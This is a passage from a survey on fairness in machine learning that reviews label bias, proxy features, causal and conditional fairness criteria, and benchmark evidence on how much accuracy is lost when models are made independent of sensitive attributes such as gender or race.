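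When the training and test data were both unaltered, independence left accuracy about the same or reduced it for every combination. When the training data were biased and the test data were not, independence improved accuracy for the disadvantaged group mainly if the bias came from blurred images and the sensitive attribute was easy to predict from the image. It offered little benefit when patients were missing or mislabelled. Where the attribute was hard to predict, independence substantially reduced accuracy for both groups, perhaps because the features that revealed the attribute also revealed the disease.

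The result for mislabelled patients is less encouraging than the theory of Blum and Stangl or the simulations of Wick and colleagues, but the settings differ. Blum and Stangl's theorems describe the best rule under an exact constraint, whereas adversarial training only approximates independence and may damage other features. The unaltered datasets also need not have equal base rates, so parity may have been the wrong target even for correct labels. Enforcing equalised odds, the goal of the conditional method, cannot recover the right rule when positives are mislabelled, even in Blum and Stangl's model.

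### What evidence could settle it

*Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (2019) notes that true labels are difficult to learn from biased ones without further assumptions. A more direct approach is to check some of the labels. In the bank example, the records show 30 women with strong files as defaulters. If the records are biased, 20 of these women actually repaid, and an auditor who checked five of the 30 at random would then miss the bias less than 0.2 per cent of the time. Such an audit can be small, but it requires a more reliable source than the original label, such as payment receipts or a biopsy, rather than a second opinion from someone with the same prejudice.

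In *ABCFair*, Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) used a rare dataset with both biased and unbiased labels. It contains people's guesses about the school results of 856 students, along with the actual results. The researchers trained models on the guesses. When they measured accuracy on the guesses, fairer models were less accurate. When they measured it on the actual results, fairness and accuracy rose together, and the methods with the better trade-off on the guesses did worse there.

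*ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) describes a similar reversal on student data with biased and unbiased labels. The researchers who collected the biased labels had primed the annotators against male students, so the result shows how biased labels can affect an evaluation, but not how common such bias is. Defrance and colleagues describe datasets with both kinds of label as "rare and often small". The five census tasks in the same benchmark have about 620,000 to 3.2 million records each, but only one set of labels.

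Later outcomes can replace a guess or a rating, but often only for some people. A bank learns whether an applicant would have repaid only if it lends the money. If it refuses all women, it will never discover that its records were wrong. *Don't Throw it Away!* (2022) discusses this selective labels problem and a common correction, which gives an observed outcome more weight the less likely the bank was to observe it. The estimates become unreliable when the chance of observing an outcome is small, and weighting can't make up for outcomes that the bank never observes. Lending to a few randomly chosen applicants would provide the missing evidence, at some cost to the bank. Outcomes can also be biased, like the re-arrest labels in COMPAS.

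Data from several sites provide a weaker test. If women have a lower recorded rate of a disease at one hospital but not at others with similar patients, that hospital's referral or labelling practices are a likely explanation. A gap that appears at every hospital may be biological, or it may reflect a prejudice that all the hospitals share. Differences between sites can also be real, because hospitals serve different populations.

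Few evaluations use correct labels because unbiased data are rarely available. As Jones and colleagues point out, anyone who had an unbiased dataset could train on it directly instead of using these methods. Researchers therefore usually simulate bias or add it to real data, as Jones and colleagues did, but neither approach is likely to reproduce the full complexity of real bias. A small audited sample could still serve as a test set, though it would be too small to train on.

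## Whether features that predict both attributes may be used

Some features, such as a moustache, are evidence of both gender and rated attractiveness. Even with correct labels, dividing the features into two separate sets does not work for these. If the moustache goes into z_Y, that code reveals that the person is almost certainly a man, and if it goes into z_S, its information about attractiveness is lost when the user discards z_S. A shared code, z_R, can hold such features, but the user must still decide whether the classifier may use it.

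### Unfair predictions from independent labels

The problem can arise even if Y and S are independent, because an encoder can produce exact codes for them only if the input determines both. *On the Fairness of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Abbati and colleagues, 2019) proves that when the input mixes Y and S, even the best possible predictions can violate demographic parity.

Their counterexample has a single yes-or-no input, which is 1 only if Y and S are both 1. Suppose, for instance, that half of all men and half of all women have a disease, and that a test detects it in every sick man but never in a woman. Of 100 men and 100 women, only the 50 sick men test positive. The other 150 people test negative, and 50 of them are sick women, so someone who tests negative has a one in three chance of being sick. A classifier that predicts disease with probability 1 after a positive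 test and one third after a negative test predicts it for a third of the women and two thirds of the men. If it always picks the likelier label, it predicts disease for half of the men and none of the women.

No encoder can fix this, because every woman has the same test result as a healthy man. Equal rates would require the classifier to ignore the test. Locatello and colleagues acknowledge that predictions that are both good and fair may be impossible in such cases, regardless of the representation, and that real data may be less extreme.

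They also measured how unfair ordinary encoders are when the labels are independent. They used 12,600 VAEs trained without labels on seven image datasets with known factors such as shape and size. For each pair of factors, they treated one as the target and the other as sensitive, and trained a classifier to predict the target from the code. The unfairness score was the average distance between the predictions for one value of the sensitive factor and the predictions overall. It reached 15 to 25 per cent on five of the seven datasets.

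Locatello and colleagues found that more disentangled codes tended to give fairer predictions. Higher scores on five of six standard measures of disentanglement were associated with lower unfairness on every dataset. The association was strongest for a measure that is high when each number in the code helps to predict only one factor. Accuracy explained part of the association, since factors are easier to predict from disentangled codes. When they compared models of similar accuracy, the association weakened, and on one dataset it did not hold for most of the measures.

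A developer without sensitive labels cannot measure unfairness directly, but may be able to reduce it by choosing the most accurate classifier. In one experiment, that classifier was fairer than a randomly chosen one 84.2 per cent of the time. This approach is unlikely to work as well when the target and sensitive attributes are correlated, because a classifier can then gain accuracy by using the correlation.

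### Excluding proxies

The strictest rule is never to use a feature that predicts both attributes, because it is a proxy for the sensitive one. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) describes institutions that keep "green and yellow and red lists for variables". It is unclear how strong an association should put a variable on the red list, and simple measures can miss associations that hold for only part of a group. According to *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, features can also reveal gender in combination, as a browsing history does.

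There is no agreed definition of a proxy. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) surveys definitions, some based on statistics and others on causes or intentions. If any correlation with gender makes a feature a proxy, then working hours and almost every other predictor of income in the Adult dataset are proxies. A narrower legal definition, which *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) attributes to Prince and Schwarcz, covers only features that predict the outcome because of their association with the protected characteristic. Under that definition, a moustache is a proxy if it predicts lower ratings only because raters mark men down, but not if raters dislike moustaches themselves.

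Deleting a proxy can also leave its influence in place. Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, consider a proxy P that affects another feature X:

$$X = \alpha S + \beta P + \text{noise}$$

Suppose P is a foreign-sounding name, X is years of work experience, and employers' reactions to such names have left these applicants with two fewer years of experience each. A hiring model without access to names still penalises them for the missing years, but if names are included as an input, the model can use X − βP, which adds the two years back. An ordinary regression of experience on names would not give the right β, because it would also include any effect of ethnicity on experience that does not pass through the name.

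### Accepting some routes

Another answer is that a model may use a shared feature if the sensitive attribute affects the outcome through it in an acceptable way. *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017) requires the prediction for a person to stay the same if their sensitive attribute had been different, along with everything that the attribute would have changed. A looser version rules out only influence through unfair causal paths. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) explains that the two versions coincide if every path counts as unfair.

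The standard example is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, which in 1973 admitted 44 per cent of the men who applied and 35 per cent of the women. Ritov, Sun and Zhao (2017), in *On conditional parity as a notion of non-discrimination in machine learning*, recount the explanation that women tended to apply to more competitive departments, and that after adjustment for department there was a small bias in favour of women.

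Kilbertus and colleagues call department choice a resolving variable, meaning that gender affects it in a way people accept as non-discriminatory. In their terms, a sceptic objects to every route from gender to the decision unless a resolving variable blocks it, while a benevolent observer objects only to routes that pass through a proxy. In both cases, a person has to decide which variables count as resolving variables or proxies. Someone who believes that certain departments discourage women from applying would not accept department choice as resolving.

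American discrimination law has a similar idea, called business necessity. *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (2024) explains that this doctrine may allow a decision-maker to use features that correlate with a protected attribute if they are important enough to the decision. *Mind the Gap* (2024) proposes a stricter rule, under which the attribute may affect the score along a route only as much as it affects the true outcome along that route.

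A model can also use part of a feature. *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (2018) estimates how much a person's value differs from the value expected given the sensitive attribute and other causes, then uses that difference to rebuild the feature without the unfair effect. If unequal coaching lowers women's test scores by five points, the model adds five points to each woman's score, which preserves the differences among women's scores.

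### Equal treatment of similar people

Conditional parity requires predictions to have the same distribution in every sensitive group among people who share the value of a chosen variable. It does not require a causal graph. If the variable is the department, the criterion compares men and women who applied to the same department. If it is the target Y, the criterion is equalised odds, and if no variable is chosen, it is demographic parity. Ritov and colleagues point out that conditional parity applies to codes as well as predictions.

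The criterion can fail to protect anyone if the variable it conditions on is itself a proxy for the sensitive attribute. In a segregated city, an insurer that treats everyone in a postcode alike satisfies conditional parity given postcode, even if it charges far more in minority neighbourhoods. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) warns that a decision-maker could choose the variable to game the system, and recommends leaving the choice to domain or legal experts.

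Ignoring such variables can hide unequal treatment. In an example from *Capuchin* (2019), a college admits half of its male and half of its female applicants but treats the sexes differently within each department. This could happen if one department admitted only men and another of the same size admitted only women.

### One loan applicant

The answers can lead to opposite decisions about the same person. The following case uses the distributions in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. Two groups of equal size have S = 1 and S = −1, and 88 per cent of the first group and 12 per cent of the second would repay a loan. Each person has a financial record, R, which follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 1 for people who would repay and on −1 for those who would not. The lender also knows each person's wealth, W, which equals R + S on a suitable scale. The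 chance of repayment given all this information depends only on wealth:

$$P(\text{repay}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2W}}$$

An applicant from the second group has a record of 0.5 and therefore a wealth of −0.5. Her chance of repaying is 27 per cent. Someone who saw only her record would estimate 73 per cent. The table gives the most accurate rule under three versions of conditional parity:

| The lender must treat the groups alike among | Rule | Accuracy | Decision |
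|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | Approve the top half of each group | 61% | Approve |
| People with the same repayment outcome | Approve if R is above 0 | 84% | Approve |
| People with the same wealth | Approve if W is above 0 | 92% | Refuse |

She is in the top 14 per cent of her group, so she benefits from demographic parity. She also benefits from equalised odds. A lender who accepts wealth as a legitimate basis for the decision would refuse her. Banning every feature that correlates with the group would leave the lender with no features to use, because even the financial record is better on average in the first group.

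Now suppose that group membership affects repayment through something other than wealth, and that the financial record reflects only whether a person repays. The lender has computed W by adding a bonus or a penalty for the person's group, so W does not measure wealth. Refusing the applicant because of W is then profiling, and a lender who objects to profiling would use R and approve her.

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* proves that these two stories produce the same joint distribution of group, repayment and both scores. Every accuracy, error rate and correlation is therefore the same in both, and no statistical test can show whether the refusal is based on wealth or on group membership. Having access to the separate features helps only if someone knows what they measure.

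Kilbertus and colleagues turned this example into a theorem. Even if people have agreed which variables are resolving, no criterion that uses only the joint distribution can determine in general whether the most accurate predictor discriminates along an unaccepted route. The proof relies on effects that cancel exactly, as when subtracting S from W leaves a score unrelated to the group among people with the same outcome. If we assume no such cancellations occur, data can sometimes distinguish one causal graph from another, but Kilbertus and colleagues argue that they arise naturally when people design predictors. Even a lender who knew the graph would still have to decide whether to accept wealth as a route, since past discrimination may have caused the difference in wealth.

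### Building a causal graph into the codes

Some two-code methods take the causal judgement as an input. Kim, Shin and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Disentangled Causal Effect Variational Autoencoder*, use a graph to sort the features before training. On Adult, they placed race, age and native country among the features that gender does not affect, and all the others among those it does. The encoder learns one code for each set. The code for the affected features must be independent of gender, but the other code may correlate with it. The model then estimates what a woman's record would have been if she were a man:

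1. The encoder infers both codes from her record.
2. The program changes the gender to male.
3. The decoder recomputes her income and the affected features, and the unaffected features stay as they were.

In one example, a woman who attended a women-only school would have gone to a different school had she been a man, but her year of birth would be the same.

A further penalty makes the predicted income the same before and after the change. This removes every effect of gender on income, including any that passes through education or occupation, so the method belongs with the strict form of counterfactual fairness. The graph protects only features that correlate with gender but are not effects of it. On Adult, the method's accuracy and fairness were comparable to those of a competing method that used the complete graph. The competing method did worse when Kim and colleagues gave it an incomplete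 graph.

They also edited CelebA photographs to add or remove moustaches, and present women with moustaches as a success. Jang and Wang cite "a girl with a mustache" as a typical failure of causal models. These judgements are compatible because they concern different edits. Adding a moustache should not change gender, since moustaches do not cause gender, but changing a man into a woman should remove his moustache. A model that has learned only the correlation between moustaches and gender cannot distinguish these cases.

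Hwa, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Enforcing Conditional Independence for Fair Representation Learning and Causal Image Generation*, require the code to be independent of S given Y, on the grounds that some correlations between S and Y may be benign. They train two discriminators to tell real codes from codes drawn at random from people with the same Y. One also receives S as input. If this gives it no advantage over the other, the code contains no information about S beyond what Y provides.

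They tested this on pictures in which the brightness of one pair of spots was sensitive and the brightness of another pair was not. Both pairs helped to predict the label. The constraint reduced accuracy from 94 per cent to 84 per cent, and reduced a measure of dependence between the code and the sensitive brightness from 0.432 to 0.055. They say a fair classifier could reach at most 83 per cent accuracy, but their description of the data implies a maximum of 87.5 per cent, so the method lost somewhat more accuracy than fairness required.

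The model predicted sex in 1,270 portraits from three African and three European countries, with skin type as the sensitive attribute. Accuracy was 96.6 per cent with the constraint and 93.0 per cent without it, and the average gap in true-positive rates between skin types was 5.0 percentage points with the constraint and 11.5 without it.

The generated portraits still included the headwraps that women in some sub-Saharan cultures wear. Hwa and colleagues say this is because the constraint preserves the effect of skin shade that passes through sex. But the constraint should exclude a shared feature like this. If headwraps are more common among darker-skinned women than among other women, a code that records them depends on skin type even when sex is known. The headwraps probably came from another part of the representation, or from dependence that training had not removed.

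### Who draws the graph

Jang and Wang object that causal graphs require domain knowledge that is not always available, as does *CAD-VAE*. Work on CelebA supports this objection, since Kim and colleagues list smiling among the attributes that gender affects, while Funke and colleagues treated the two as causally unrelated. Changing a person's gender in a photograph may therefore change the smile under Kim and colleagues' assumption, but should not under Funke and colleagues'.

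Such choices can reverse a conclusion about fairness. *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms* (2026) compared two graphs for the same heart-failure records, one based on an expert's knowledge and the literature and one inferred from the data by an algorithm. The part of the disparity due to common causes was positive with the expert's graph but strongly negative with the inferred graph. The direct and indirect effects also almost vanished with the inferred graph. The expert's graph may not be a reliable standard either, since it came from one person and was drawn after the data had been collected. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that experts are not guaranteed to agree.

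*Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (2026) groups variables into clusters and needs only partial knowledge of how the clusters affect each other, so it can be used when the graph is not fully known. On three standard datasets, including Adult, it had the best average results among comparable methods. But the true graphs for these datasets are unknown, so the researchers measured unfairness with graphs from earlier papers.

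*Causal Humility* (2026) separates uncertainty about the causal graph from disagreement over whether a known route is legitimate. More data or a better experiment may reduce the uncertainty but can't resolve the disagreement. In educational testing, for example, a difference in ability is usually an acceptable reason for two groups to answer a question differently. *Equality, Equity, and Causality in Fairness Research* (2026) stresses that this depends on what the test is meant to measure and how people will use it. A difference in vocabulary may be an acceptable reason for unequal scores in a language exam but not in a mathematics exam, even if the answers show the same pattern.

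## How large the accuracy loss is in measured comparisons

In experiments, hiding a sensitive attribute lowers a model's accuracy by anywhere from almost nothing to about 20 percentage points. Many of these results come from researchers testing their own methods. They choose the datasets, competing methods and settings, so comparisons by other researchers deserve more weight.

### Digits on coloured backgrounds

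In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Algorithms in Representation Learning through Fairness Metrics* (2021), Reddy, Sharma and colleagues compared several methods on handwritten digits with coloured backgrounds. In their dataset, CI-MNIST, the target is whether a digit is even or odd, and the sensitive attribute is whether its background is blue or red. They could set the correlation between the two in the 50,000 training pictures, but all four combinations were always equally common in the test pictures.

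They tested three families of methods. LAFTR trains an encoder against an adversary that tries to predict the sensitive attribute from the code. CFAIR is the method of Zhao, Coston and colleagues, with one adversary for each value of the target. The third is the Flexibly Fair VAE, whose encoder was a convolutional network, a type designed for images, so the fairest comparison for it is an ordinary convolutional network. The table gives accuracy, with the parity gap in brackets:

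| Method | No correlation | Correlation 0.8 | Correlation 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 95% (0.02) | 81% (0.35) | 56% (0.86) |
| LAFTR, parity version | 96% (0.01) | 92% (0.15) | 65% (0.70) |
| CFAIR | 94% (0.02) | 82% (0.35) | 55% (0.91) |
| Ordinary convolutional network | 96% (0.01) | 88% (0.21) | 56% (0.88) |
| Flexibly Fair VAE | 91% (0.02) | 71% (0.55) | 51% (0.97) |

These figures make the methods look better than they are, because Reddy and colleagues reported the best setting for each measure separately. The accuracy and the parity gap in one cell may come from different models.

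Bias grew with the correlation for every method. At a correlation of 0.98, the classifier on the Flexibly Fair VAE's code was right about half the time and had a parity gap of 0.97, so it was predicting from the background colour instead of the digit.

Independence does not require the fall in accuracy. Colour and digit are unrelated in the test pictures, so a code that recorded only whether the digit was even would be perfectly accurate and have no parity gap. LAFTR came closer to this than the ordinary network did, and was 11 points more accurate at a correlation of 0.8. On pictures like those in the training set, the base-rate gap would be 0.8, so no classifier that satisfied parity could be more than 60 per cent accurate. The benchmark does not measure that loss because it tests only on balanced pictures.

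Bias also appeared without any correlation when one group was rare. With one blue background in every thousand pictures, the ordinary network's accuracy on blue pictures fell from 94 to 58 per cent, and its parity gap rose to 0.41. Colour and digit are unrelated here, so independence need not reduce accuracy in principle. Accuracy fell because the network had seen only 25 blue pictures of each kind. When the researchers enlarged the dataset up to a thousandfold and kept the same proportions, a version of LAFTR improved, but the ordinary convolutional network gained little from the extra pictures.

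They repeated the test on the Adult data with age as the sensitive attribute. When the disadvantaged group was people under 30, the base-rate gap in the training data was about 0.28, and the correlation between age group and income was about 0.29. On a balanced test set, the ordinary network was 71 per cent accurate with a parity gap of 0.22. A version of CFAIR trained with the usual classification loss was 75 per cent accurate with a parity gap of 0.02. The Flexibly Fair VAE was only 62 per cent accurate, and its parity gap of 0.19 was only slightly better than the ordinary network's.

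### What a fresh classifier can recover

Adversarial training stops when the adversary can no longer predict S from the code, but the code may still depend on S. The encoder keeps changing while the adversary learns, so the adversary may always be responding to an earlier version of the code. It may also miss some kinds of dependence. Suppose the code is a single number, which is −2 or 2 equally often for men and always 0 for women. Both groups average 0, so a test that compares averages finds no difference, although the distance from zero reveals everyone's gender. *Utility-Fairness Trade-Offs and How to Find Them* (Dehdashtian, Sadeghi and Boddeti, 2024) classes several adversarial methods as measuring only dependence that appears as a difference in averages.

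A better test is to freeze the encoder and train a new classifier to predict S from the finished code. If the two groups are equally common and the classifier's accuracy is a, then

$$I(z_Y;S) \ge 1 - h(1-a)$$

where h is again the entropy of a biased coin. An accuracy of 93 per cent proves that the code holds at least 0.63 bits about S. An accuracy of 50 per cent proves nothing, since a stronger classifier might do better.

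Reddy and colleagues ran this test on all their models. At a training correlation of 0.8, the new classifier recovered the background colour from the codes of CFAIR, the Flexibly Fair VAE and the parity version of LAFTR essentially every time. Colour and digit were unrelated in the test pictures, so the codes must have recorded colour directly rather than only through the digit. The new classifier had three layers, like the adversaries, so the leak does not depend on a much larger network.

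Without any correlation, the parity version of LAFTR had a parity gap of only 0.01, yet its code still revealed the colour. Its own classifier did not use that information, but a different classifier trained on the same code could. Equal predictions are therefore weak evidence of an independent code. In the same setting, the code of the ordinary convolutional network, which had no fairness penalty, revealed colour with only 56 per cent accuracy. Reddy and colleagues suspect that the fairness methods succeed mainly because their losses give the groups balanced weight, rather than because they remove the sensitive information.

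Age was easier to hide on Adult. When age and income were uncorrelated, the new classifier recovered the age group with 66 per cent accuracy from the ordinary network and 52 to 60 per cent from the versions of LAFTR and CFAIR, but 93 per cent from the supposedly non-sensitive code of the Flexibly Fair VAE. One likely reason is that the VAE has to reconstruct every column of the record, including age, while a classifier can discard whatever does not help it predict income.

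Low scores are less informative when one group is rare in the training data, because the new classifier may predict the larger group every time.

*Learning Fair Representation via Distributional Contrastive Disentanglement* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2022) reports that earlier adversarial methods had difficulty separating out sensitive information, although the paper was promoting a rival method. Akbari and colleagues also found leaks of sensitive information in language-model representations after applying the best earlier erasure methods.

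### Starting points on the standard datasets

Differences in data preparation can be larger than the losses that researchers want to measure. Han, Chi and colleagues (2023), in *FFB*, found that the accuracy reported for Adult varied by 17 percentage points between earlier papers. They therefore ran 45,079 experiments with the same data preparation and training procedure. The table gives their results for ordinary networks, before any attempt to reduce bias, with the standard deviation over ten runs after each parity gap:

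| Dataset and target | Sensitive attribute | Accuracy | Parity gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACS, employment | Gender | 81.6% | 0.6 ± 0.2 |
| German credit, credit risk | Gender | 75.4% | 7.4 ± 4.4 |
| ACS, income | Gender | 82.3% | 9.1 ± 0.3 |
| CelebA, smiling | Gender | 90.0% | 14.1 ± 1.1 |
| Adult, income | Gender | 85.4% | 16.7 ± 0.7 |
| COMPAS, reoffending | Race | 67.1% | 16.8 ± 3.5 |
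| UTKFace, age | Gender | 83.3% | 25.7 ± 1.9 |
| CelebA, attractiveness | Gender | 78.2% | 52.4 ± 1.3 |

A method that achieves parity on the employment task without losing accuracy has achieved very little, because the gap was under one point to begin with. German credit has only 1,000 records, so a method could appear to halve the gap there by luck. The network trained on attractiveness had a parity gap larger than the base-rate gap in its labels, which is about 40 points.

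Reducing the parity gap generally lowered accuracy somewhat. The best overall compromise came from penalising the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which measures dependence from the similarities between pairs of examples and needs no adversary. It worked best on tabular data and less well on images. A heavier penalty gave a smaller parity gap with most methods, the exception being adversarial debiasing, whose results showed no consistent pattern. A single published result for such a method may therefore be a poor guide to how much accuracy it usually loses.

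Han and colleagues also tested three methods on online comments, which the language model BERT had turned into numerical codes, with toxicity as the target. Greater fairness again generally came with lower accuracy, but changing the weight of the fairness penalty had no clear effect on the parity gap.

### Estimating the frontier

A comparison between methods cannot show whether all of them are wasteful. Dehdashtian and colleagues therefore tried to estimate the best accuracy available at each level of fairness. They define the frontier by minimising

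$$(1-\lambda)\cdot\text{prediction loss} + \lambda\cdot\text{Dep}(z,S)$$

for values of λ from 0 to just below 1, where Dep measures the dependence between the code z and the sensitive attribute. For equalised odds, they measure the dependence among people with the same Y.

The comparison uses two estimated frontiers. The data frontier is the best a model can do from the available inputs, such as photographs. The label frontier is the best anyone could do if they already knew the target Y and the sensitive attribute S. Results between the two may be possible with more data, but results beyond the label frontier are impossible.

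To estimate the data frontier, the program first uses a neural network to extract features from the input. The code that optimizes the objective for those features can be computed exactly, and the program alternates between computing it and improving the features. It then trains an ordinary classifier on the code and repeats the process for each λ.

On photographs from CelebA, the target was high cheekbones and the sensitive attribute combined sex and age. On census records from Washington State, the target was employment and the sensitive attribute was age. The label frontier for equalised odds was almost flat at 100 per cent accuracy, because a perfect classifier has equal error rates. The data frontier was about 20 points lower when the fairness requirement was loose and about 40 points lower when it was strict, so strict equalised odds reduced accuracy by roughly 20 points. This loss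 arises because the inputs do not determine the target, so hiding the sensitive attribute also removes information the model was using to predict. It is separate from the minimum loss in Zhao and Gordon's theorem, which concerns parity.

Dehdashtian and colleagues found no trade-off between accuracy and parity on FairFace, with sex as the target and race, in seven groups, as the sensitive attribute. Three existing methods had accuracies of 91 to 93 per cent and parity gaps of about 6 points. The estimated optimum was 94.4 per cent accuracy with a gap of 3.1 points. A classifier that knew every label had the same gap, so the proportion of women must have been nearly the same in every racial group. When base rates differ this little, neither the theory nor the experiment gives much reason to expect an accuracy loss.

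These estimates could err in either direction. The researchers used all the data without setting any aside for testing, which tends to overstate accuracy. But they also say their method is not guaranteed to find the optimum, so the true frontier may be better. A few of the pretrained models they tested on FairFace exceeded the estimated data frontier, probably because they were trained on far more images.

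One study evaluated more than 1,000 pretrained models. On CelebA, the more accurate of about 900 supervised models also had smaller differences in error rates, but even the best had parity gaps above 20 points. On FairFace, the more accurate of about 100 CLIP-style image–language models had larger fairness gaps. Neither pattern measures how much accuracy a model loses when it is required to be fair, because the models also differed in training data and design, and none was trained to meet a fairness requirement.

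### Public programmes with few places

Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, found almost no loss in four settings where a programme can help only a limited number of people or places:

| Programme | Places | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|
| Mental-health outreach to people at risk of jail, Kansas | 500 | White and non-white people |
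| Safety inspections of apartment buildings, San Jose | A limited share of 4,500 properties | Higher- and lower-income areas |
| Support for pupils at risk of dropping out, El Salvador | 10,000 | Pupils who are old for their grade and others |
| Help for school projects seeking donations, United States | 1,000 | Schools with higher and lower poverty |

They measured accuracy by precision, the share of selected cases that needed help. They measured fairness by recall (also called the true-positive rate), the share of cases needing help that the programme reached. Before any correction, recall was at least 50 per cent higher in one group than in the other, and in El Salvador the disparity reached 250 per cent.

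Researchers set a separate score threshold for each group to equalize recall without changing the total number of places. They chose the thresholds using past data and tested them on later cases. Disparities in recall shrank substantially, and precision changed by no more than one percentage point in any of the four settings.

The limited number of places may explain why the loss was so small. Suppose the outreach programme replaces 20 white people who each have a 45 per cent chance of returning to jail with 20 non-white people who each have a 42 per cent chance. On average, it would reach 0.6 fewer people who need help, which lowers precision by about a tenth of a percentage point over 500 places. Many people just above and below the threshold have similar risks, so exchanging them has little effect on precision. Rodolfa and colleagues expect larger losses where a programme has more places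 or where the data predict need much less accurately for one group.

Their results are weak evidence of how much accuracy is lost with independent codes, because the method uses each person's group when it makes the decision and equalises only recall at one threshold. A code that satisfies equalised odds must not reveal a person's group among people with the same outcome, whatever threshold or classifier the user later chooses. This much stronger requirement may explain why the estimated loss on CelebA and the Washington census data was so much larger.

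### Levelling down

A small change in average accuracy can hide a serious loss for one group. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) uses the term "levelling down" for achieving equality by making the better-off group worse off without helping the other.

They illustrate it with lung-cancer screening. Suppose a system finds 90 per cent of future cancers in white patients and 70 per cent in Black patients. By accepting more false alarms, the hospital raises the figure for Black patients to 80 per cent and decides it cannot raise it further. An equal-recall requirement then lowers the figure for white patients to 80 per cent too. For every 100 white patients who will develop cancer, the system misses ten more, and no Black patient benefits.

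Training for the highest accuracy under an equality requirement encourages levelling down, which closes the gap partly by making the better-off group worse off. Changing the decisions the model is least certain about reduces accuracy the least, and both groups have some of these. Changing uncertain decisions in both groups therefore reduces accuracy less than raising the worse-off group all the way to the other's level. A small loss of accuracy is thus compatible with levelling down, and may even result from it.

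Mittelstadt and colleagues found the same pattern when they used Fairlearn, a standard toolkit, to train decision trees on Adult under three equality requirements. Each time, the selection or success rate rose for one gender and fell for the other. They got a similar result on the German credit data with a second toolkit, AI Fairness 360. They object that researchers usually report only the difference between groups, which cannot show whether one group improved or the other got worse. They propose setting a minimum acceptable rate for every group instead.

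The public programmes differ because they have a fixed number of places. Dropping a person from one group makes room for someone from another, so the loss and the gain are directly connected.

In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) tested a range of fairness methods for image classifiers on CelebA. They found that the existing methods reduced accuracy for both gender groups, including the one for which the ordinary classifier was already less accurate. The gap narrowed because the group with higher accuracy lost more.

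They attribute this to the size of the networks. A large network can make almost no errors on its training pictures for any group, which leaves an equal-error penalty little to correct. The unfairness appears only on new pictures, where the network generalises better for one group than for the other. Methods that never check error rates on held-out pictures cannot correct this directly, but they can still narrow the gap by making the classifier worse for everyone, since a classifier that guesses at random has equal error rates across groups.

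Their own remedy was to generate additional training pictures by blending similar faces. With 10,000 real training pictures, this raised accuracy from 85.7 to 85.9 per cent for the worse-off gender and from 89.4 to 89.6 per cent overall. But the gap in true-positive rates widened from 23.2 to 24.7 points, so the remedy would have ranked below doing nothing if judged by that gap.

One comparison divided people into four groups by gender and the target attribute. With 160,000 training pictures, generating extra pictures for whichever group had the lowest accuracy raised that group's accuracy from 61.7 to 68.1 per cent, but overall accuracy fell from 87.4 to 85.8 per cent.

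Zietlow and colleagues limit their explanation to fairness measures that a perfect classifier satisfies. A network that perfectly fits training labels correlated with the sensitive attribute still violates demographic parity, so a parity penalty still has a violation to reduce during training.

### Why the measured losses differ

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the base-rate gap. For two equally large groups, parity lowers a perfect predictor's accuracy by half of that gap. The loss is 1.5 points for a gap like FairFace's, 20 points for a gap like the one for attractiveness in CelebA, and 40 points for coloured digits with a correlation of 0.8. An imperfect classifier can often lose less, as on Adult.

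The fairness measure matters as much. A perfect predictor satisfies equal recall and equalised odds whatever the base rates, so researchers who choose these measures can find small accuracy losses on data where parity would cause large ones. When the inputs don't predict the target perfectly, enforcing these measures can still reduce accuracy substantially, as the estimated frontiers show.

The accuracy loss also depends on how strictly a method enforces its requirement. In Zhao and Gordon's experiment on Adult, closing most of the parity gap reduced accuracy only a little, but a last small reduction in the gap lost several times as much. Two researchers could therefore report very different losses for the same method on the same data. Some methods cannot reach the strictest fairness levels. Dehdashtian and colleagues found that three of the five they tested did not cover the whole range,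 so comparing methods at their preferred settings may mean comparing a strict method with a lenient one.

Tuning can shift the results further. Reddy and colleagues chose the best setting for each measure on the test images. Rodolfa and colleagues fixed their thresholds before seeing the later cases, which is closer to what a user would experience.

### Losses that bought only partial independence

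Few of these experiments measured the accuracy lost by making the codes fully independent. On the coloured digits, the Flexibly Fair VAE was 17 points less accurate than an ordinary convolutional network at a correlation of 0.8, yet its code was not independent of colour, since a new classifier could still predict the colour from it.

These small accuracy losses were measured without full parity. Where Zhao and Gordon found a small loss, some of the parity gap remained. FADES and CAD-VAE lost little accuracy on smiling, but they achieved nearly equal error rates, not parity. On FairFace, the predictions at the estimated optimum were about as dependent on race as the labels were.

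Most methods in Han and colleagues' benchmark penalise dependence on the sensitive attribute in the predictions, not in the code. Their accuracy losses therefore come from making one classifier's predictions fairer, which does not ensure that another classifier trained on the same code will be fair. Nobody tried to hide people's group membership in the public programmes.

Adding a margin to these figures would not give the accuracy loss that full independence requires. The smallest possible loss is at least as large for a fully independent code as for a partly independent one, but a measured loss also includes any avoidable loss from the method used. The erasure experiments of Akbari and colleagues came closer to measuring the loss from full independence directly, and that loss varied with the language model and the strength of the correlation.
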